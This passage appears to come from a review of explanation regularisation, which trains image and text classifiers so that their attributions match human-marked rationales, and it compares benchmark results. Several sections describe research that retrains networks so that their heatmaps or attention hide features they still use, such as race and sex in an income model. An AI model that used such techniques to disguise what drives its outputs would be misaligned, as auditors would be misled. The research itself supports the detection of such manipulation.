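A toy experiment on the earlier example of points on a plane supports the theory. A three-layer network trained with a gradient penalty still had a decision boundary that varied with the irrelevant feature. It was trained without *weight decay*, a standard penalty on the squared size of a network's weights that makes the network smoother. With strong weight decay, the gradient penalty produced a boundary that did not vary with the irrelevant feature. Robust training produced nearly the same boundary without weight decay.

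The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a function that is flat at the data points but not between them, which the tanh example did not show. However, it tested only one small network on two-dimensional data.

### Training on changed inputs

The remedy that Heo and colleagues propose is to use the human marks to change the inputs. If a person has marked a region as irrelevant, the label should stay the same whatever that region contains. Their loss for an image x with label y is:

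ℓ(f(x), y) + a · max ℓ(f(x + εm), y)

The first term is the ordinary task loss. In the second, m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the others, and ε is a change to each pixel of at most κ in either direction. The maximum is over all such changes, so the model trains on the version of the irrelevant region that causes the largest loss. The number a sets the weight of the second term.

In the tanh example, suppose the positive class is correct and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The task loss is 0.03, but it rises to 2.58 when x₂ becomes −1. The second term can therefore detect the shortcut that the gradient penalty missed, provided κ is large enough. If κ were 0.5, x₂ could not fall below 0.5 and the output would hardly change.

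Computing the exact maximum is impractical for most networks, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- *Random noise* replaces the maximum with an average over random changes to the irrelevant region.
- *Adversarial perturbation* searches for a damaging change by following the gradient of the loss, usually for seven steps.
- *Interval training* calculates a range for each layer's values that is guaranteed to cover every allowed change. It then trains on the worst output in the final range. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks.

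The adversarial search shares a weakness with the gradient penalty. If the search starts where the tanh classifier is flat, the gradient gives it almost no information about which way to go. Interval training doesn't have this problem because it covers the whole range at once.

They tested these methods, alone and combined with the gradient penalty, on three datasets with known shortcuts. The first is a harder version of Decoy MNIST. One half of each image, chosen at random, shows a digit. The colour of the other half indicates the label, except in the test images, where it corresponds to a different digit. The second contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the background is the shortcut, and the third is the skin images.

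The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group of images it classifies least accurately. The groups are the ten digits, the two kinds of leaf, and three kinds of skin image (malignant, benign with a patch, and benign without a patch).

| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
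| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval training | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial perturbation | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Gradient penalty and interval training | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The gradient penalty helped on all three datasets, so the sceptical argument doesn't imply that it is useless, but it left a lot of room for improvement on the digits. The 46.2% figure may also overstate how well the penalty works, since separate runs with penalty strengths from 5 to 1,000 gave between 21.5% and 36.2%. Heo and colleagues tuned weight decay as well as penalty strength for the main comparison, which might explain the difference.

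Using another attribution method in the penalty did not help. A penalty on integrated gradients gave a worst-group accuracy of 17.6% on the digits. In a small image Transformer, a penalty on attention maps gave 8.1%, the same as training on labels alone. The integrated gradients result suggests that a method that can reveal a shortcut in a finished model may still work badly as a training signal.

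The networks' gradients suggest why the combination did so much better on the digits. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the coloured half was tiny (0.0023) but still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. Interval training left a much larger gradient on the coloured half (6.7), but only about a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. Heo and colleagues infer that the penalty suppressed the network's response to both halves, probably by making the network too smooth. Interval training preserved the response to the digit but did not fully remove the response to the colour.

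### Many irrelevant features

Changing the inputs works less well when a large part of the input is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each exactly equal to the correct answer y in the training data. There is one relevant feature, which equals y plus some random error with variance 1/K. Training adds independent random noise, with a variance of 1, to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are:

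- 1/(D + K) on each irrelevant feature
- K/(D + K) on the relevant feature

If K = 10, the relevant feature gets half the total weight when there are 10 irrelevant features, but only 1% when there are 990. Each irrelevant feature is too noisy to be reliable on its own, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise and recovers y.

In the harder Decoy MNIST, half of the image is irrelevant and every pixel in that half reveals the label, which helps explain why random noise did so poorly there. The calculation doesn't apply directly to adversarial perturbation, which can change all the pixels together so that the changes don't cancel. The difficulty there is finding the worst change among so many. A gradient penalty acts on every irrelevant pixel without a search, which may be why it works well with adversarial perturbation.

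The amount of irrelevant material also affects how serious the problem with gradient penalties is. Heo and colleagues made their version of Decoy MNIST harder because all the methods did about equally well on the original, where the shortcut is a small square. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on the original of 22.4% for training on labels alone and 85.4% with the gradient penalty.

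Two of these researchers had worked with Heo on the earlier paper, and their own method returns to penalising gradients. The penalty applies to the largest gradient in a region around each training point, where only the irrelevant features vary. If the gradient is small throughout that region, the output can't change much within it. For the tanh classifier, a large enough region would include x₂ = 0, where the gradient is 60. On the original Decoy MNIST, the method's best version reached 94.7%. On the skin images, its best version reached 78.2%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary gradient penalty and 70.9% for that penalty combined with interval training.

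### How much of the shortcut remains

Each figure for skin lesions is an average of three runs, and the gradient penalty's result had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, larger than its gain over training on labels alone. With the penalty, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A classifier could produce that pattern just by predicting cancer less often. Adding adversarial perturbation gave a better balance, with about 70% accuracy on both groups.

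Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch more directly, by painting over patches in benign images with an average colour:

| Training | Accuracy with the patch | After painting over it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 99.0% | 62.2% |
| Interval training | 98.5% | 81.6% |
| Gradient penalty and interval training | 99.6% | 82.5% |

Even the best of these models still seems to have used the patch, though some of the fall may come from the painted area itself, and the results varied greatly between runs (standard deviations of 10 to 17 points). The larger fall with adversarial perturbation fits the idea that a search can miss the worst change. This test has no figures for the gradient penalty alone, so it can't show how much a model trained with that penalty still relies on the shortcut.

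Dembinsky and colleagues made a similar comparison with more control over the shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a type of background that usually matched the item, or a colour cast over the whole image. One method penalised attribution outside the clothing, and another rewarded attribution that matched its outline. A third also trained the model on copies of the images with everything except the clothing blanked out.

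Training on the blanked copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut stopped predicting the label, about three times the best average gain from the attribution penalties. It also did the most to shift the models' reliance from the shortcut to the clothing, measured by showing them each one separately. It worked less well for the colour cast, because blanking out the background doesn't remove a tint from the clothing.

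The attribution penalties acted on input gradients, and most of the improvement in agreement with human marks appeared in input gradients and closely related methods. The improvement was weaker and less consistent in SHAP and in methods that cover parts of the image. We would expect this pattern if training had partly changed the attributions without changing the features behind the predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. In some settings the penalised models did rely less on the shortcut, and the researchers don't conclude that the penalties never change behaviour.

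### A different explanation for the gains

As with the sentiment models, better scores might also come from general regularisation, which makes a model smoother or its training more stable regardless of what people marked. Ghitu and colleagues found some support for this when they varied the share of training images with annotations. On Decoy MNIST, changing this share made almost no difference to several methods, including the gradient penalty, while changing the weight decay made a large difference. They suspect that weight decay was responsible for much of the success of earlier methods, or was at least essential to it. On a harder set of skin images, however, fewer annotations slightly reduced accuracy for most methods.

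These arguments leave four questions for experiments on trained models:

- Can a model's attributions change substantially while its predictions stay the same?
- Do classifiers trained on human rationales rely more on the words people marked, according to methods that the training did not use?
- Do the gains disappear when the marks are random or wrong, as they should if the human reasons matter?
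- When a model does rely more on the features people marked, does it become more accurate on unfamiliar data?

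## Whether attributions can change while predictions stay the same

The tanh classifier and the two-layer Transformer are only theoretical constructions. The sceptical argument depends on real networks being able to behave like them, and in 2019 and 2020 several groups deliberately trained networks that did.

### Retraining a network toward a different heatmap

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) took three image networks that could already sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained each one further on its ordinary classification loss plus λ times a second loss that depended on the network's attributions.

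This is the joint loss of explanation regularisation with a different target. In one version, the second loss was the mean squared distance between the attributions and a frame around the edge of the image, whatever the image showed. In another, it was the total attribution on the pixels that the original network had scored highest, so the penalty normally applied to irrelevant features was applied to the features that seemed to matter most. A third version pushed the centre of the heatmap (the attributions drawn as an image) away from its original position.

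They used two attribution methods in the loss. *Grad-CAM* combines gradients with the activity of a late layer into a coarse heatmap. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output score among the parts of each earlier layer in turn.

The original networks classified 72% to 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and retraining lowered their accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On 10,000 validation images not used in retraining, Grad-CAM heatmaps changed as intended 67% to 99.9% of the time when the loss used Grad-CAM. With LRP, the range was 27% to 99.9%. The researchers chose the thresholds for success themselves, but the changes clearly generalized beyond the images used in retraining.

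The change carried over to other attribution methods unevenly. This table gives the share of images on which each method highlighted the frame, with LRP and gradients both measured at a late layer:

| Network | Method in the loss | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
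| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

A non-guided attribution would therefore have exposed some of these changes and missed others. LRP would have exposed nearly all the changes made through Grad-CAM, but gradients would usually have missed those made through LRP. Heo, Joo and Moon think changes carry over from one method to another because all three use gradients in some form, but they can't explain why the effect is so lopsided.

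A harder target was to swap the elephant and fire engine heatmaps in pictures that contained both objects. With LRP in the loss, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. So at least this kind of training can't always produce the chosen attribution.

These results would mean little if the retrained networks had begun to use different parts of the image. Heo, Joo and Moon tested this on a DenseNet121 retrained so that Grad-CAM gave low scores to the pixels it had originally scored highest. They gradually perturbed the input images and measured how much the predictions worsened. Perturbing pixels in the order of the original heatmap harmed the original and retrained networks almost equally, while using the order of the new heatmap did less harm than a random order. The retrained network therefore still depended on regions that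 scored low in its new heatmap. This is the most important control in the study, but it covers only one combination of network, method and target.

Another example is even closer to explanation regularisation. A network that predicted people's incomes had high LRP scores for race and sex. The researchers retrained it with a target LRP score of zero for both, and its accuracy stayed essentially the same. A developer who sincerely wanted to stop the network from using race and sex could have used the same loss and got the same heatmap. The unchanged accuracy is consistent with the network still relying on race and sex, or with it having switched to other features that carry similar information.

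Attributions that average over many inputs were harder to change. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. To change VGG19's SmoothGrad heatmaps visibly, Heo, Joo and Moon had to accept a drop of around 10% in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses), compared with about 1% for the other changes. This fits the tanh example, where the gradient was tiny at the data points but not between them.

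### Why predictions leave the gradient partly free

A loss of one or two points still leaves room to suspect that the networks changed their predictions in some relevant way. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed that in principle no loss is necessary. Their argument concerns the region where real data lie:

1. An input made of D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional space. Most points in the space of possible images look like static. Anders and colleagues assume, as many researchers do, that realistic inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, d.
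2. The training loss and the test loss depend only on the model's outputs on that surface.
3. At each point on the surface, the gradient has some components along the surface and others that point away from it. The outputs on the surface fix the components along it, since these measure how the output changes from one realistic input to the next. They don't fix the others.
4. Near any point, we can choose coordinates so that the last D − d of them are zero on the surface. Now add the term v₍d+1₎x₍d+1₎ + … + v₍D₎x₍D₎ to the model. The term is zero for all realistic inputs, so their predictions stay the same. But it changes the slope in each direction off the surface by whatever amount we choose for v.
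5. Anders and colleagues prove that such local additions can be joined into one smooth function. If d is much smaller than D, nearly all the gradient's components are free, and the gradient can come close to any target heatmap. With suitably scaled scores, the mean squared difference is at most d/D.

That bound is an average over all D components, so it allows a larger mismatch in the few directions that the data do fix.

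They illustrate the argument with a made-up bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Suppose the bank adds a third feature, taxes, which is always 40% of income. Then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
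|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the original score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the altered score | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either gradient, projected onto the data | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Gender now looks negligible, although it matters exactly as much as before. For a man whose income is 1 on the bank's scale, gradient times input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. These add up to 1.0, the same total as for the original score, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the problem.

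The last row shows projection, the remedy that Anders and colleagues propose. It removes the components of the gradient that point away from the data and keeps the ones that the predictions determine. The two scores then get the same explanation, in which gender dominates again. Projection can't show whether the model uses income or taxes, because applicants' taxes never vary separately from their income.

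Anders and colleagues also tested trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They trained a second network to copy the outputs of the first but produce heatmaps shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the new heatmaps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also held for test images. A single altered network produced the new heatmap under input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. After projection, the heatmaps of the original and altered networks looked similar again. Training a network to change the projected heatmaps directly was much less successful.

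The hard part of projection is finding the surface. For the digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours. The colour photographs were too sparse for that, so they trained another network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect finding the surface for larger collections such as ImageNet to be difficult and take a lot of computation.

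How much a model's gradients can conceal its reliance on a shortcut depends on how the shortcut varies. If tint changes gradually across otherwise similar photographs, the model's predictions on them determine the gradient in that direction. But the data contain nothing between the words "film" and "movie", so the gradient at either word can be almost anything, as it was for the tanh classifier. Replacing one word with the other still shows whether the prediction depends on that choice, because both versions of the review are realistic inputs.

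The problem affects SHAP as well as gradients. SHAP can evaluate a model on unrealistic combinations of features, and Sarpong and Commey describe results in which a model's behaviour on those combinations made its explanations misleading. They recommend restricting SHAP to realistic inputs.

### Changing the picture instead of the model

Attributions can also change when the model stays fixed and the input changes slightly. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that, for example, the heatmap for a dog resembled the heatmap for a cat. They tested six attribution methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

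Their explanation is geometric. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. As an input moves along this surface the output stays constant, but the direction of the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. If h is the gradient scaled to length one, then for two inputs p and p₀ on the surface:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

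Here λ_max is the greatest curvature nearby (not the weight λ in the joint loss), and d is the distance along the surface. C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharply its activation functions bend. Standard networks use activation functions with a sharp corner, so the gradient can change direction abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues largely recovered the original heatmaps by computing them on a copy of the network with these corners rounded.

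Anders and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and change the model, so curvature does not set the same limit in their argument. Their argument is the relevant one for explanation regularisation, because training changes the model. The result on altered photographs is more relevant to how far to trust a single heatmap.

It is also debatable whether that result exposes a fault in the attribution method. The gradient correctly measures the network's slope at both the original and the altered photograph, and the slope differs between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests often measure a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method, partly because they pay too little attention to differences in the network's outputs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) tries to make gradients more stable between similar inputs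 by changing the network. It combines training on deliberately altered inputs with smoothing of the network's internal features. However, such training may not stop a network from learning a misleading heatmap. Heo, Joo and Moon also moved the Grad-CAM heatmaps of a network they had trained to resist small changes to its input.

### Attention on penalised words

For text, the clearest evidence comes from Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They marked certain words in each text and added this penalty to the task loss:

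−λ log(1 − attention on the marked words)

The penalty is zero if the marked words get no attention, and it grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the marked words were useful or indispensable, and they trained separate models on texts without those words to find out how useful they were. In one task, they added a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and marked the whole review. Only the review is related to the label, so a model that didn't use it could do no better than guessing. In another task, the label was the gender of a biography's subject, and the marked words were the pronouns they had used to assign that label.

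The table gives results for BERT with λ = 0.1:

| Task | Accuracy without marked words | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention on marked words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |
| Gender in a biography | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
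| Admission from reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 76.2% | under 0.1% |

In the first two tasks, the penalised models must have relied heavily on the marked words, since accuracy was much lower without them. The evidence from the physician and surgeon task is weaker, because the marked gender words added only about two points to accuracy. From each training run, Pruthi and colleagues chose the version of the model that put the least attention on the marked words while staying within 2% of the original accuracy. The table therefore shows how far attention can fall without much loss of accuracy, rather than where training usually ends.

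They traced how two smaller models did this on the gender task. The first was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and passes information between neighbouring words before applying attention. After training, they set its attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. The vectors for other words contained information about the pronouns, much as the vectors for "dull" and "lifeless" contained information about "film" in the earlier Transformer example.

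The second model applied attention directly to separate word vectors, so information could not leak between words. Setting its attention on the pronouns to zero reduced accuracy to about 50%. During training, the pronouns' vectors had grown longer, which made up for their small weights. An attention weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

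The penalty sometimes changed predictions. On the sentiment task, the model with separate word vectors fell from 70.7% accuracy to 48.4% with λ = 1, and the BiLSTM fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to minimize both losses at once.

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention is an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention in BiLSTMs agreed poorly with gradients, with average rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.47. They also replaced the attention weights of trained models, and in one negative film review they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the output.

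Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights replaced by hand, separately for each text, don't come from a trained model. They therefore trained complete models to copy an ordinary model's predictions with different attention. On four datasets, the new models' F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original ones, and their attention differed from the original by 58% to 74% of the maximum possible distance. This confirmed that such models exist, though their attention changed less than it had when Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand.

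Wiegreffe and Pinter also found evidence that ordinary attention is informative. They used attention weights from different models as fixed word weights in a simple classifier that considers each word separately. On long film reviews, weights from an ordinary model gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights gave 0.863, and weights from a model trained to have different attention gave 0.700. They conclude that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. This is a reasonable defence of attention in ordinary models, but it offers little support for using attention in an explanation loss, because training then optimises the attention weights directly.

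### Possible, but how common?

Researchers trained most of these models to have misleading attributions. These results show that a model can match a target explanation on thousands of unseen inputs while still relying on the same features as before, but not how often training on human rationales causes this mismatch. Text classifiers can, however, develop a similar mismatch without anyone intending it.

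Explanation regularisation also trains attributions toward a target, using a loss of the same form, but human rationales usually mark features that predict the label, so one way for a model to reduce the explanation loss is to use those features. The experiments with arbitrary targets did not allow this. A good classifier has no reason to rely on the frame of every photograph, or on pixels in the shape of a 42, so a network could meet those targets and stay accurate only by separating its attributions from the features it used. Anders and colleagues ruled out a change in the features used explicitly, by requiring the new network to copy the old one's outputs.

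Models can predict the same class but have different attributions, even when they are trained without an explanation loss. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values on cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and in 34.4% of a separate set of comparisons between pairs of neural networks. The models were different functions and may have used different features, so these low correlations don't show that the attributions were wrong.

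*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models trained from different random initial weights often had markedly different attributions even when they predicted the same class. Some of this variation may be in fine detail. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared attributions over image regions and found that the correlations between models stayed stable across random seeds.

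*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) found much less disagreement on two small datasets, about house prices and wine quality. Among models with similar accuracy, SHAP gave different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. When the top features differed, changing them usually did not show that each model was more sensitive to its own top feature, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from SHAP rather than the models. The datasets had only 8 and 11 features, and Spieker and colleagues call such weak disagreement uncommon in the literature.

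They also changed the features with near-zero attributions. On average, 26% to 33% of these features still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the set tolerance. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, so even without an explanation loss, a low attribution was an unreliable sign that a feature didn't matter.

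## Whether guided classifiers rely more on the words people marked

Most networks in those experiments had an arbitrary or misleading target. Ferreira and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in classifiers trained on ordinary rationales. If guidance makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, then attribution methods not used in training should also give those words higher scores. If only the guided method's scores change, training has probably reduced the explanation loss without changing what the classifier relies on.

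They trained sentiment classifiers on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, with a setup close to that of *ER-TEST*. Both studies used the same pretrained Transformer (BigBird-RoBERTa-base) and the mean absolute error as the explanation loss. Depending on the version, the guided attribution was top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input. They trained each version from 15 random seeds, while *ER-TEST* used three.

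Two newer methods, too slow or memory-hungry for use in training, served only as checks:

- *ALTI* estimates how much each token's vector contributes to the output of a layer's attention. It takes account of the vectors as well as the attention weights, so a small weight on a long vector still counts. It then combines the layers much as rollout does.
- *DecompX* splits every vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through the whole network, including the feed-forward steps that ALTI leaves out. One version stops before the classification head, the final step that turns a vector into class scores. The other continues through the head.

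On ordinary classifiers, ALTI and DecompX were better than the other methods at identifying words that changed the prediction when removed or were enough to produce it on their own.

### Agreement with the marked words

Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every marked word in a text is paired with every unmarked word, AUC is the percentage of pairs in which the marked word has the higher score. An AUC of 100 means that every marked word outranks every unmarked one, and random scores give 50 on average.

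The earlier example, "A dull and lifeless film", has six such pairs. Before guidance, "dull" and "lifeless" each got more attention than "A" and "and" but less than "film", so the AUC was 4/6, or about 67. After guidance it was 100.

This table gives the average AUC on held-out sentences from the same source as the training data, for classifiers trained with the ordinary joint loss. Each row is a way of training and each column is a method of examining the result:

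| Guided attribution | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised attention's own score by 43 points and left DecompX's almost unchanged, but ALTI's rose by 5.5 points. That is about twice the standard deviation between seeds, so the change is probably real, though small compared with the change in attention. The researchers also annotated 50 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses by correcting marks suggested by a language model. On these reviews, attention's score rose from 51.9 to 69.7, and ALTI's rose by only 1.2 points, from 66.2 to 67.4.

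An average AUC could stay the same while the scores of individual words changed a lot. To check for this, Ferreira and colleagues compared how guided and ordinary classifiers ranked the words in each text. They used the disagreement between two ordinary classifiers trained from different seeds as a reference level. With attention guidance, the non-guided methods showed little disagreement beyond that level.

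They also calculated the AUC for each layer, using both attention and DecompX. Attention guidance affected only the top layer. They describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss, meaning that training reduces the loss without producing the intended change. The classifier can attend to the marked positions and still use other words, as in the copying example. The layer results fit that account but don't show how information from any particular word moves through the network.

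Stacey and colleagues found that attention in an unguided layer did shift toward the premise. Their measure was coarser because it summed attention over a whole sentence, and they used a different model and task. These differences may affect whether guidance spreads to lower layers.

Guiding rollout or gradient times input barely changed even the guided scores. The explanation losses show why. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, it fell to 0.030 for attention and 0.032 for rollout. When they trained on the joint loss, the explanation loss fell to 0.040 for attention but only to 0.064 for rollout, twice what training on it alone had achieved.

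They then raised λ in steps to 100. Both explanation losses eventually reached their minimum, but the task loss increased as they fell, and it increased more with rollout. A loss on rollout restricts the network much more because it acts directly on every layer's attention, whereas a loss on top-layer attention can influence the lower layers only through the vectors they pass upward. This trade-off contradicts the usual argument for explanation regularisation, which assumes that reducing one loss helps reduce the other.

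### Forcing the explanation loss down

In the joint loss, a classifier can trade a poor explanation for a better task loss. Ferreira and colleagues removed that option by turning the explanation loss into a constraint:

minimise L_task subject to L_expl ≤ b

They first trained on the explanation loss alone to find out how low it could go, then set the limit, b, close to that value. During training, the weight on the explanation loss adjusted automatically to enforce the limit. They accepted a version of a model only if its explanation loss on validation data was less than 1.1 times b. None of the runs with the ordinary joint loss would have met this criterion.

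| Guided attribution, constrained | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX with head | DecompX without head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

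Even under the constraint, guiding attention did not raise DecompX scores. Guiding rollout raised every score in the table and changed the layer-by-layer results throughout the network. When the guidance covered all the layers, DecompX scores rose by about 18 points with the head and 24 without it. The earlier result therefore can't be explained by DecompX scores failing to respond to training on rationales.

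The distinction between local and global methods doesn't explain all the results, though. Gradient times input also covers the whole network, and constraining it raised the score for DecompX with the head by only 2.8 points.

The next table gives F1 scores as percentages. "Movies" is a set of 399 long film reviews with human rationales, and the Amazon reviews cover films and television programmes.

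| Training | Same source | Movies | Yelp | IMDb film reviews | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint loss | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint loss | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradient times input, joint loss | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
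| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradient times input, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The classifiers with constrained rollout rely most on the marked words, as measured by DecompX, but they did worse than ordinary classifiers on all five datasets. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words doesn't seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar text. However, the classifiers with constrained rollout lost 3.3 points on text from the same source and only 1.5 to 2.5 points on text from other sources. They seem slightly worse in general, with no sign of a special weakness on unfamiliar text.

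The fall from 91.0 to 75.8 with gradient times input is weaker evidence about reliance, though it looks much worse, because unstable training could account for much of it. Only about one seed in three reduced both losses, so the researchers had to train extra models to get 15 results. Even among those, the standard deviation on Movies was 15.1 points.

The rationales themselves may be part of the problem. People rated the sentiment of individual phrases in these training sentences, and a rule converted the ratings into marked words, so nobody highlighted reasons directly. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, prepared the same collection this way and report that an average of 46% of the words in a sentence were marked. In one of their examples, the rule marked "the greatest family-oriented", including "the".

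This makes the AUC harder to interpret. Suppose a sentence has five marked words and a classifier relies entirely on one of them. If the other four rank no better than the unmarked words, the AUC is (1 + 4 × ½)/5, or 60. The ordinary classifiers could therefore score 58.5 while relying heavily on a few decisive words that people marked. To reach 80, a classifier has to rank most of the marked words highly, including some that carry little sentiment. A constraint that forces this could easily reduce accuracy, even if relying on the right words is good.

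### Plausibility as a guide to accuracy

The ordinary joint loss somewhat improved performance on unfamiliar text. With attention guidance, F1 on Movies rose by 2.1 points and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the higher average to fewer runs that generalised badly, which supports the earlier suspicion that guidance makes training more stable. The constrained version's attention matched the human marks even more closely, but the improvement disappeared.

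They also checked whether anything a developer could measure would identify the individual models that did best on unfamiliar text. Neither F1 nor DecompX plausibility on the original source was clearly related to F1 on Movies. Plausibility on the unfamiliar text itself was no better a predictor, for either Movies or the 50 annotated Yelp reviews.

This last comparison had to use gradient times input, because ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory on reviews that averaged 786 tokens. There may also have been too little variation to find a relationship, since the DecompX score had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between seeds among ordinary classifiers. The result is still discouraging for a developer who hopes to choose a robust model by how closely its attributions match human marks.

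### Other models and tasks

All of these results come from one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but results from Kamp and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, at least for accuracy. They guided last-layer attention in four pretrained models on 14 versions of six tasks. Each model's average F1 improved in six to eight of the 14 cases, though not the same ones for every model. When the task was to recognise arguments on new topics, guidance improved BERT's F1 by 14% but did not help Pythia or GPT-Neo, which read text only from left to right. Kamp and colleagues did not check these models with other attribution methods, so the accuracy gains don't show whether BERT came to rely on the marked words.

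*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a replication. The researchers guided a single set of attention weights in BERT's eighth layer. The guided model scored 0.539 for overlap with human marks, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT. Deleting the most-attended words reduced confidence by 0.447 in ordinary BERT and 0.417 in the guided model, so the new highlights were no more influential than the old ones by this test. The new highlights did better on a test that kept only the highlighted words, where confidence fell by 0.057 in ordinary BERT and rose by 0.013 in the guided model.

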